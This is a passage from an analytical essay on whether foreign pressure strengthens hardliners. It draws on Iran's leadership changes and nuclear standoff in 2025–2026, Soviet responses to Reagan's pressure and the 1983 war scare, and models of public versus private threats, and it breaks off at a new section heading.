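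Even here, the attack may have affected only the timing. Khamenei had said in February, seven weeks earlier, that Iran might go to 60 per cent if it needed to. Iran's negotiators also returned to Vienna the week of the attack.

The stockpile then grew unevenly. In 2023, during an informal understanding with Washington, Raisi's hardline government cut production of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent from about 9 kilograms a month to about 3, before raising it again. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

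### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next planned round of talks between Iran and the United States, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. In a leaked assessment, American intelligence estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years.

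The bombing disrupted inspections immediately. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran soon passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* reports that Araghchi nonetheless agreed on 9 September 2025 to a procedure for resuming inspections. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions, and Iran called the agreement void. Iran formally ended the agreement after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution on 20 November, according to the Arms Control Association's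 *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Renewed diplomatic pressure thus helped keep inspectors out of the sites after the bombing had closed them.

| Attack | What it damaged | Estimated delay | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Up to two years; disputed | Expanded 20 per cent enrichment and moved it to Fordow |
| Natanz, July 2020 | Centrifuge assembly workshop | One to two years | Planned a replacement under a mountain |
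| Natanz, April 2021 | Power supply and centrifuges | At least nine months | Enriched to 60 per cent |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Main enrichment plants | A few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
| War from February 2026 | Nuclear sites again | Unknown without inspections | Refused to give up its uranium; later offered inspections on conditions |

The case for bombing is stronger than the last column suggests. Iranian officials said in late 2025 that the country was no longer enriching uranium, which neither sanctions nor secret sabotage had achieved. But the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The strikes reduced Iran's ability to enrich and left outsiders knowing much less about what remained.

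### Who took office after Khamenei's death

In its last report before the 2026 war, dated 27 February, the IAEA said that successful US-Iranian talks would help restore inspections. The United States and Israel attacked the next day, killing Ali Khamenei and much of the military command.

| Person | Position during 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mojtaba Khamenei | Supreme leader from 8 March |
| Ahmad Vahidi | IRGC commander from 1 March, confirmed in August |
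| Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr | Secretary of the Supreme National Security Council from 24 March to August |
| Mohsen Rezaei | Military adviser to the supreme leader, then Zolghadr's successor |
| Hossein Taeb | Head of the Basij, the IRGC's volunteer street force, from August |
| Masoud Pezeshkian | Still president, with less say over the war |
| Abbas Araghchi | Still foreign minister, but Ghalibaf led the main talks |

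The clerics of the Assembly of Experts chose Ali Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him, reportedly under pressure from the IRGC (Farhadi 2026, *Iran*). Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* names Taeb, a former IRGC intelligence chief and longtime confidant of Mojtaba, as the man said to have strong-armed the clerics. Mojtaba had been wounded in the attack that killed his father, wife and child, and he had not appeared in public by early December.

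Zolghadr's appointment followed another killing, that of the previous secretary, Ali Larijani, who had spent decades holding rival factions together. In *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger* (2026), the political scientist Roya Izadi describes the change as a move from political mediation towards the security apparatus.

Pezeshkian lost influence within days. In early March he apologised to Iran's Gulf neighbours for Iranian strikes and said the armed forces had acted on their own. He withdrew the apology after public criticism from the IRGC. By July, officials and experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran's new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (2026) considered both him and Araghchi largely sidelined.

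### Negotiators accused of surrender

Araghchi's reversal over Hormuz in April fitted that account, though Mehran Kamrava of Georgetown University in Qatar warned against dividing Iran's leaders into civilian, military and clerical camps. In The New Arab's *How the US-Israel war has cemented the IRGC's grip on Iran* (2026), he called the three "institutionally and organically intertwined". But members of the Iranian delegation in Islamabad publicly contradicted one another on 23 and 24 April, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre (2026), a think tank.

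American strikes on southern Iran in June, during the negotiations, gave opponents of talks a new argument but did not stop the memorandum from going ahead. Amir Hossein Sabeti, a member of parliament from the Paydari Front, said that Washington wouldn't even keep up appearances, The National reported.

The anger became public in July at Khamenei's funeral, after the truce had begun to fail. Salem's *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure* (2026) reports that mourners around Pezeshkian chanted "death to the compromiser" and that a crowd threw rocks at Araghchi until he fled. Hardliners had claimed for months that the men who signed the agreement were staging a soft coup while the new leader was in hiding. *Why Iran hardliners are alleging a 'coup' after the US agreement* (Indian Express, 2026) describes their earlier campaign against the deal, which they said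 guaranteed neither sanctions relief nor control of the strait.

The establishment resisted them. Mahmoud Nabavian, a leading accuser, and another critic of the deal lost their seats on parliament's National Security Commission, according to DNA India's *Iran in turmoil after Khamenei's death*. An analyst quoted there thought Ghalibaf was pushing such people aside because they had become too great a liability. Most of the men who gained power that summer were generals with long careers in the system, and some were willing to bargain.

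### From the August appointments to December

On 11 and 12 August Mojtaba Khamenei made or confirmed several appointments. Rezaei, who had commanded the IRGC from the early 1980s until 1997, replaced Zolghadr. Taeb, who had helped crush the protests of 2009, took over the Basij. Keath and Rising (2026), in *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran*, describe a leadership preparing for a long confrontation and for unrest at home. Rezaei threatened to stop all oil exports from the Gulf, but also told Pakistan's mediator that a deal was possible if the United States carried out the June terms.

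In September Iran set seven conditions for reopening Hormuz. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists them as an end to the blockade, an end to American threats, an end to the war on Iran and its allies, the withdrawal of US forces from the region, compensation, sanctions relief and the release of frozen funds.

Hardliners pressed for tougher terms after the US midterm elections. The news site Raja News warned against giving Trump an easy exit, and Mojtaba Khamenei warned against the "slightest inclination towards submission", according to Gulf News. But Iran added no formal demands. On 9 November Qatari diplomats delivered an Iranian proposal to the White House that was softer in some respects than Iran's June position. It suggested that inspectors could return within two days of American acceptance, and one Iranian official said Iran might drop its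 demand for tolls in the strait.

Two days later Rezaei said that not "a single particle" of enriched uranium would leave the country. Araghchi told Iranian media that the seven conditions stood but their timing was open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026). He also said that Washington had not responded positively. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed a peace agreement, according to Sputnik's *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). On 4 December Rezaei ruled out any concession.

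### Are the new leaders more pragmatic?

Trump said at the G7 summit in June that Iran's new leaders were smart and "far less radicalized". The November proposal and the Hindustan Times account both give this claim some support. In that account, six men, including Pezeshkian and Araghchi, make the biggest decisions together, and more decisively than Ali Khamenei did.

Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Reinhard Schulze, a German scholar of Islam, who also counts six men but names Taeb and the head of the judiciary instead of Pezeshkian and Araghchi. Both lists include Vahidi, Rezaei, Ghalibaf and Ali Abdollahi, the chief of the general staff. Schulze acknowledges that he is describing informal power, so neither list settles whether the civilians have a real say.

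Iran's top leaders still disagree. In November Khamenei ordered an end to the state of "no war, no peace" and gave Pezeshkian the task. According to Al-Mustafa, in *Can Iran break its own deadlock?*, Pezeshkian took this as room to negotiate, while Ghalibaf stressed deterrence. Al-Mustafa thinks the two differ more in method than in purpose.

The same men can be both pragmatic and hardline if "pragmatic" means that they calculate well and will make deals when the terms suit them. Ali Khamenei never closed the Strait of Hormuz, but his successors have kept it shut for months. The Hindustan Times article also reports nearly 700 executions in 2026 under Taeb's supervision. These leaders may be easier to bargain with over shipping and inspections but harder to move on uranium.

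### What had changed before the war

The IRGC was gaining power long before February 2026. *Iran's Post-Conflict Political Structure* (Heiran-Nia, 2026) traces its rise to the weakening of the middle class and the exclusion of reformists, and concludes that the war sped up a change already under way. The government's massacre of protesters in January, with no foreign attack in progress, shows how far it was already willing to go to keep control.

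Izadi gives more weight to the war. She argues that Iran was never an "IRGC state", because civilian institutions limited the Guards and both earlier supreme leaders publicly told the armed forces to stay out of politics, at least 13 times in all between 1979 and 2014. The two accounts agree on the direction of change but differ over whether civilians would have kept a veto without the war, which nobody can observe.

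### Killing, war and threats

Foreign pressure could have strengthened Iran's hardliners in three ways. Killing officials changes who is left to govern, war gives soldiers authority whatever the enemy demands, and threats discredit Iranians who negotiate with the country making them. All three operated together in 2026, but the war of June 2025 allows a partial comparison.

In that war too, Israel killed the IRGC's commander and attacked while talks were under way, but Ali Khamenei survived. When hardliners accused Pezeshkian of seeking to normalise relations with the West, Khamenei called for unity and rejected the attacks on him, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. In August 2025 Larijani, whom the Guardian Council had barred from the 2021 presidential election, became secretary of the security council, and Araghchi reached his agreement with the IAEA a month later. So an attack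 during talks was not enough by itself to put generals in the main posts. The obvious differences in 2026 were that Khamenei and Larijani died and the war lasted much longer, though a second attack during talks may also have done more damage than the first.

The effect of killing is the easiest to isolate, at least for particular posts, because Larijani's death opened the post that Zolghadr filled. But his death doesn't explain why the post went to a general, and the war itself may have contributed to that. Izadi offers some separate evidence on the effect of war from a survey of 2,667 Iranians, which was under way when Iran and Israel clashed directly in April 2024. After Iran's missile attack on Israel on 13 April, the share who strongly opposed a political role for IRGC figures fell by 35 percentage points. That is a remarkably large change, and the people interviewed before and after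 the attack may have differed. President Raisi also died in a helicopter crash before the survey ended, which may have affected some answers.

The effect of threats is the hardest to isolate. Heiran-Nia cites reports that the January protests and the American military build-up had strengthened Mojtaba Khamenei's position before any bombs fell. This is the closest 2026 case to a threat without an attack, but the protests alone could explain his stronger position. Officials and experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer said that Trump's threat to annihilate Iran's civilisation had helped hardliners, but he made the threat during a war.

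Two attacks during talks could have discredited the negotiators even if officials felt no humiliation, because the attacks could have convinced them that talking offers little protection. Suppose officials once thought that talks cut the chance of an attack from 50 to 10 per cent. If an attack would do 10 units of harm, talks prevented 4 units of expected harm. If officials now think that talks cut the chance only to 40 per cent, talks prevent just 1 unit, and Araghchi has lost most of his argument for them.

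Iran blames threats for the lack of inspections. It told the IAEA it could not discuss monitoring while Washington publicly threatened its nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. But the offer to readmit inspectors had reached the White House only days before the agency circulated that reply, so Tehran was at least partly using the threats to bargain.

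## Soviet records on the 1983 war scare and Reagan's pressure

Iran's rulers have released almost nothing about their deliberations, so accounts of the changes of 2026 depend on appointments, leaks and speeches. Better evidence exists for the Soviet Union. After it broke up in 1991, historians gained access to some of its leaders' papers and many of its allies' files, and former officials published memoirs. Ronald Reagan's presidency, from 1981 to 1989, is the most useful period for studying pressure. Reagan pressed Moscow hard in his first term, and during his second Mikhail Gorbachev accepted limits that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Historians still disagree about whether the pressure caused that change or delayed it.

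### How far to trust archives and memoirs

Papers written at the time record what officials told each other before they knew how events would turn out, but the Soviet records have large gaps. The archives of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, have never been generally open to scholars. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, therefore relies heavily on the files of the KGB's East German and Czechoslovak partners, which Moscow did not always trust. Officials also wrote what their superiors wanted, and KGB stations abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

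Intelligence reviews can draw on intercepted messages and observed troop movements, which are good evidence of what forces did but weaker evidence of why. The most thorough American review is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials.

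Recollections given years later can be shaped by knowledge of how events ended. In 1988 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, recalled that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that Washington should ignore them in either case. Reagan's diary for 18 November 1983 contradicts this. He wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, published McFarlane's account alongside the diary entry after the State Department had quietly deleted the account from an official history.

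Self-interest distorts memoirs as well. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington until 1986, had worked for better relations and so had a motive to conclude that confrontation failed, just as the Americans who designed it had a motive to credit it with winning the Cold War.

### From missile defence to Able Archer

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight. At the time, each superpower relied on its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Soviet planners feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and that a shield would stop the rest. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, wrote in the party newspaper *Pravda* that Washington was seeking the ability to strike first.

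The KGB was already looking for signs of such a strike under a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The signs it planned to watch for included unusually full car parks in Washington, large blood drives and the evacuation of museums. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan denounced the attack, while Soviet officials said they had taken the airliner for a spy plane. In late September Andropov declared that recent events had "finally dispelled" any illusion that the Reagan administration's policy might improve.

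NATO was meanwhile preparing to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, in response to new Soviet missiles aimed at the region. A Soviet specialist put the Pershing II's flight time at five to six minutes, which would leave almost no time to react. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on these weapons. In December they refused to set a date for resuming the talks on long-range missiles.

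NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November, shortly before the walkout. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an imaginary war. NATO held such an exercise every year, but Soviet officers knew that an exercise could hide an attack, because their own army had used one as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

### The case for real alarm

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, was the first to say that the exercise had frightened Moscow. He said the KGB sent its stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and he concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to war might have begun.

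The advisory board also relied on the actions of Soviet forces, which flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. They suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have more aircraft ready for combat, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded that some forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, though it found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge".

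In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) regard the board's report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because the board alone had access to all the American intelligence files. They add that the 1983 exercise had provocative new features, such as American aircraft taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. If he had advised raising it, each side might have responded to the other's precautions with more of its own, as in the spiral model.

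In February 1984, a confidential article in the Soviet General Staff's journal argued that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that they were hard to tell from preparations for a large attack. Because the article was confidential, it was not propaganda aimed at the West. However, an officer writing for other officers has his own reasons to urge vigilance.

### The case that the scare was exaggerated

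Miles traces most accounts of a near-war back to Gordievsky's recollections. No copy of the urgent telegram has turned up in the archives, and KGB officers who served in Washington at the time did not remember it. Miles also argues that RYaN was too incomplete to set off an alarm. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made, and the list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. This is a good argument about the computer system at the heart of RYaN, but it applies less well to the reporting orders, which stations had already received.

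Records of the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, are harder to reconcile with a real war scare. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. On 24 November it decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Andropov was too ill to attend, but his colleagues had held an emergency meeting without him the day after Soviet forces shot down the airliner, and would presumably have done the same if they had expected a nuclear strike.

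The response to a false alarm on 26 September also suggests that Soviet commanders did not fear an attack. When a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Soviet generals and diplomats later denied almost unanimously that they had feared an attack. They may have been reluctant to admit to panic, but the Politburo records support their denials.

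The two sides also disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, when the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, and argues that a frightened command would have stayed on alert. The board says it ended on 11 November, the day the exercise finished. If the board is right, this argument fails, because the alert continued through the simulated strikes.

Soviet leaders probably did not expect an imminent attack, though some commanders may have taken real precautions, and the closed KGB files could change this conclusion. Both sides of the debate accept that Moscow feared a slower threat, and Miles's own documents show Soviet-bloc analysts worrying that the United States would gain lasting military superiority. Andropov told the East German security chief in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war".

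American analysts had judged in May 1984 that the talk of war was mainly propaganda. The board mainly criticized them for not weighing the harm that would follow if they were wrong. Suppose they had given an 80 per cent chance to propaganda and 20 per cent to real fear, and that ignoring real fear would do ten times as much harm as reassuring someone who was only pretending. The expected harm would be 2 units (0.2 × 10) for ignoring the warnings and 0.8 units (0.8 × 1) for taking them seriously. A government faces the same choice when it hears that its threats are frightening a rival, even if it thinks the rival is probably bluffing.

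### Who could use the fear

Fear of American superiority was useful to some Soviet officials, whether or not they shared it. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, pressed the political leaders for more military spending, urged industry to prepare for war and compared the United States with Nazi Germany. In a March 1983 speech he said that the party and government were preparing industry, farming and transport for a possible switch to a war footing. The board estimated that military procurement rose by 5 to 10 per cent that year, apparently at the expense of civilian goods.

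The Politburo removed Ogarkov from his post in September 1984, which would have been harder if the threat had made him indispensable. His case is therefore weaker evidence that threats strengthen hardliners than it first appears. In a report obtained by the National Security Archive, the CIA said it did not know how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created the scare or used it for their own purposes.

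### Three accounts of pressure and reform

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, worked on Soviet policy in Reagan's White House and helped draft a January 1983 directive that made change inside the Soviet system an American aim. He argued that Soviet leaders would reform only when failure at home and firm resistance abroad left them no easier option. Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994), which draws heavily on interviews with Reagan's officials, describes a campaign to exhaust the Soviet economy through an arms race in advanced technology, limits on Western credit and equipment, aid to Afghan rebels and efforts to lower the price of oil, the main Soviet export. In this account, reformers won because hardliners could no longer offer an alternative the country could afford.

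Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *The Great Transition* (1994) that Gorbachev changed Soviet policy because he had rethought it, not because the American buildup forced him to. Archie Brown, an Oxford political scientist, argued in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that nobody else then in the Politburo would have gone nearly as far. Two Soviet insiders said the pressure did harm. Dobrynin wrote in his memoir, *In Confidence* (1995), that Reagan's hard line strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted to answer in kind. Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, believed that Reagan's approach had made reform nearly impossible after Leonid Brezhnev's death in 1982.

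The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in a winter 2000–01 article that economic decline was the main reason for Soviet retrenchment. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1970s, the military took a very large share of output, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making Western firms more productive. Even conservatives in the army and the KGB came to accept that the Soviet Union had to retrench, which left Gorbachev's critics without a convincing alternative.

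Reagan mostly applied pressure by building weapons, restricting trade and using harsh language. He rarely demanded that Moscow do a particular thing by a deadline or face consequences. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence about prolonged hostility than about ultimatums.

### Dated decisions

| Date | American policy at the time | Soviet decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | Missiles arriving in Europe; Reagan had softened his language in January | Politburo chooses Konstantin Chernenko |
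| March 1985 | Arms talks about to resume in Geneva | Politburo chooses Gorbachev |
| July 1985 | SDI research growing | Leadership approves new missile-defence research |
| February 1987 | SDI continuing; Reagan and Gorbachev had met twice | Gorbachev separates the talks on intermediate-range missiles from SDI |
| January 1989 | Reagan about to leave office | Gorbachev announces a cut of about 14 per cent in military spending |

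Andropov died in February 1984, when relations with Washington were close to their worst. His colleagues passed over the younger Gorbachev for Chernenko, who was 72 and sick. Arkady Volsky, an aide to Andropov, said years later that Andropov had recommended Gorbachev and that other officials had cut the recommendation from a speech. This fits Arbatov's view that pressure delayed reform. But Chernenko had spent his career working closely with Brezhnev, who had pursued better relations with the West, so he was not an obvious choice for hardliners. Aging leaders protecting their own positions could have chosen him even without tension with Washington.

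Thirteen months later Chernenko died too. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister and a veteran of the confrontation, nominated Gorbachev. The published record of the meeting consists mostly of praise for his energy and experience. The Soviet Union had lost three leaders in 28 months, and a healthy man of 54 had an obvious attraction. Supporters of Pipes can reply that the Politburo wanted energy partly because it was falling behind the United States. Brown objects that Gorbachev's colleagues expected him to make the existing system work better, so they can't have been choosing the concessions that followed.

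Soviet military spending gives the bankruptcy theory little support. The CIA estimated that it grew by roughly 2 per cent a year from the mid-1970s, with no lasting jump after Reagan took office, so the 1983 rise in procurement that the board reported may have been brief. Gorbachev's first five-year plan, for 1986 to 1990, still called for faster growth in military spending. If the military took 15 per cent of output, and its budget grew by 4 per cent a year for five years while the economy grew by 2 per cent, its share would rise to about 16.5 per cent. That would hurt a stagnant economy, but most of the burden was there before Reagan.

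Falling oil prices did far more damage to Soviet income, but the collapse came in 1986, after the Politburo had chosen Gorbachev. It can explain some of his later policies but not his selection.

### The Soviet answer to missile defence

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, studied the Soviet response to SDI in a 2017 article that used the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a party official who had dealt with arms policy. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large set of research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Weapons designers had wanted many of these projects before Reagan's speech, and SDI helped them win approval. This is some of the clearest documentary evidence that an American programme helped a Soviet interest group that opposed restraint.

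But the gain was limited. Scientific advisers, including some with the transnational contacts that Evangelista studied, told the leadership that decoys, extra warheads and other countermeasures would defeat a shield at much lower cost. The Soviet Union never built a counterpart to SDI. Podvig concluded that SDI complicated arms control and did not make Moscow give up its missiles.

SDI at first made Gorbachev less flexible in negotiations. When he met Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he tied every cut in missiles to limits on SDI, and they reached no deal. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, publicly urged the Soviet Union to drop this condition. He argued that a space shield would be as useless as the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. Alexander Yakovlev, Gorbachev's reformist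 ally in the leadership, gave him similar advice. On 28 February Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty that followed in December removed the Pershing II and cruise missiles. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

Supporters of pressure can fairly credit it with part of the INF Treaty. The Soviet walkout of 1983 had failed to stop the American deployment, and Gorbachev then made large concessions to get the missiles removed. NATO had offered from the beginning to give up its missiles if Moscow gave up its own, so a Soviet official could show his colleagues what they would get in return for a concession. Reagan, by contrast, would not trade SDI for anything, and talks about it stayed deadlocked until Gorbachev set the issue aside.

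The best evidence that competition weighed on Gorbachev comes from notes that his aide Anatoly Chernyaev took before the Reykjavik summit. Gorbachev warned his colleagues that without an agreement the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race that it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. He may have exaggerated to win over doubters, but he was speaking privately and Chernyaev recorded his remarks at the time, so the notes are better evidence than a memoir.

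### Reagan's softer line

In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for dialogue and imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple finding that they had much in common. Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of late 1983 had changed Reagan's policy, and his diary entry of 18 November supports her. According to Jones and colleagues, he reacted more dramatically in June 1984, calling the Soviet preparations "really scary" after reading a CIA memorandum, but that was too late to explain the speech.

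The change was also less abrupt than it looked. Reagan had met Dobrynin privately in February 1983, before the "evil empire" speech, and his aide Jack Matlock, who helped write the January address, has said the president always meant to negotiate once he had rebuilt American strength. Reagan was also running for re-election in 1984.

Moscow was slow to respond in kind. Gromyko gave a harsh speech in Stockholm two days after Reagan's speech, and in May the Soviet Union withdrew from the Los Angeles Olympics. The board found that public warnings of war, intelligence collection and military preparations all seemed to accelerate in Chernenko's first months. Gromyko visited the White House in September, and in January 1985 the two governments agreed to new arms talks. The Soviet return to negotiation therefore began under Chernenko, before Gorbachev took power and eight months or more after Reagan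 changed his tone.

Dobrynin believed that Gorbachev could not have begun his reforms if Reagan had kept up his earlier hostility. The dates fit this view, but they fit a delayed effect of the pressure equally well. The walkout had achieved nothing, and Soviet officials may have needed a year to admit it.

### Evidence that could separate pressure from reassurance

In 1984 Reagan began offering reassurance while keeping up the pressure. SDI and the missile deployments continued, and in 1986 the United States began sending advanced anti-aircraft missiles to the Afghan rebels. Comparing Soviet policy before and after January 1984 therefore can't isolate the effect of either pressure or reassurance, and the change of leaders in Moscow makes the comparison even less useful.

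The minutes of the Politburo and of the Defence Council, which oversaw military policy, would help most if Russia opened them fully. If officials who had opposed concessions began to favour them in 1983, while Reagan was at his most hostile, and cited the missiles or the cost of competing, pressure would explain the change. If they changed their minds only after the January speech or Gromyko's visit, and cited American conduct as proof that a bargain was possible, the case for reassurance would be stronger. If political leaders granted larger requests from the armed forces in 1983 but refused requests from late 1984, that would suggest that American hostility had helped the military and that its easing had hurt them.

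Personal reassurance from Reagan cannot explain some of Gorbachev's early choices. Gorbachev suspended the deployment of Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe in April 1985 and stopped nuclear tests that August, before he first met Reagan in November. He could have taken both steps because of economic strain, because of his own convictions, or to win over Western opinion.

In January 1986, two months after that first meeting, Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed determined to end the arms race. Chernyaev thought Gorbachev wanted to free the country from that burden and saw little risk in doing so, because Gorbachev believed nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed. Chernyaev did not write down what had convinced Gorbachev that the country was safe.

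## Threats made in public and threats made in private

When Reagan met Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin in February 1983, he asked Moscow to let two families of Pentecostal Christians emigrate. They had been living in the American embassy in Moscow since 1978 because they were not allowed to leave the country. Reagan said he would not boast if Moscow let them go. They left that summer, and he kept his word.

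Governments can make threats in public or in private. A public threat is easier to believe because backing down would hurt the government that made it. It also makes yielding harder for the target, because everyone can see who gave in.

### Why a public threat is easier to believe

A government that would never fight can threaten war as easily as one that would. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explained how a threat could still carry information. In his model, each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the penalty that people at home impose for retreating from a public confrontation, and these grow as the confrontation goes on. Leaders who don't want to fight therefore do best to back down early, so one who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight.

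The target's leader also has an audience. If both leaders have taken a public stand, backing down becomes harder for each of them, and they can reach a point where neither will back down.

Scholars disagree about how much audience costs matter in practice. In a 2012 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. But people do seem to expect such costs. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans and found that people in a threatened country recognise that the other side's leader would suffer at home for backing down. It made no difference whether that leader ran a democracy or a dictatorship.

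Private threats also carry some information. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) argued that any threat on an important matter risks a breach in relations, since the other state may start arming or look for new allies. A government that does not intend to fight has a reason to avoid that risk. In 1876 Russia privately asked whether Germany would stay neutral in a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Bismarck's discouraging answer was also private, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

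### Kurizaki's model of secret threats

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, gave both governments a domestic audience and let the threatening one choose its channel. The game has three moves:

1. The threatening government makes its threat in public, makes it in private, or leaves things as they are.
2. The target gives way or refuses.
3. If the target refuses, the threatening government fights or backs down.

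In Kurizaki's model, neither side knows how willing the other is to fight. Whichever leader backs down is punished at home if the threat was public, but not if it was private. Private threats are therefore less credible, because a leader can bluff without risking that punishment. They can still be as effective as fully credible public threats, because the target finds it much easier to give in.

The inequality v + p·c ≥ s shows why. Suppose a government would lose 4 units by giving up a programme, so v is −4. The government is certain that its rival would carry out a public threat, but thinks there is only an even chance that it would carry out a private one. The table gives the smallest harm, c, that would make the government yield.

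| Loss from yielding in public (s) | Harm needed, public threat | Harm needed, private threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |

A public threat works better than a private one when yielding in public would embarrass the target only a little. If yielding in public would be very humiliating, a private threat works better, even though the target suspects it may be a bluff.

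Secrecy also helps the threatening government, since it can back down if the target refuses rather than fight a war to save face. But that government has to care more about the result than the credit, and the target needs some way to disguise what it gives up. Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would draw the line by force if an arbitration panel failed to settle it. The British member of the panel then sided with the three Americans on the main points, and London could present the outcome as a judge's ruling. The two Canadian members refused to sign it.

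The model fits autocracies less well. In Tehran, a minister's most dangerous critics may sit on the council that discusses the secret message, so keeping it out of the newspapers only partly protects him.

### Tests on officials and on the public

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tested whether officials believe private threats, using over 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They trained a statistical model on hand-coded passages to identify Soviet expressions of willingness to use force and signs of concern in White House papers. They then compared the two measures week by week.

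Soviet military acts, such as stopping a convoy, worried the White House most. In the working-paper version of their study, Katagiri and Min estimated that a private threat from a senior Soviet official had slightly more than half the effect of such an act, while public threats had no statistically significant effect. They think this is because public statements are too numerous and address too many audiences. American monitors recorded more than 10,700 Soviet statements on Berlin alone.

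All the effects were small. One more private threat from a senior official raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by 2 or 3 per cent in the short run. The diplomats who wrote the cables had already picked out the private remarks that seemed important, which may exaggerate the effect of private threats. The study measures alarm, so it can't show whether Americans became more willing to concede or which of them gained influence.

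*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), an experiment on the American public, found that both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and that public threats had a slightly larger effect. The studies may differ because a survey respondent reads one clear threat, whereas Kennedy's staff had to find it among thousands of messages.

### Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union

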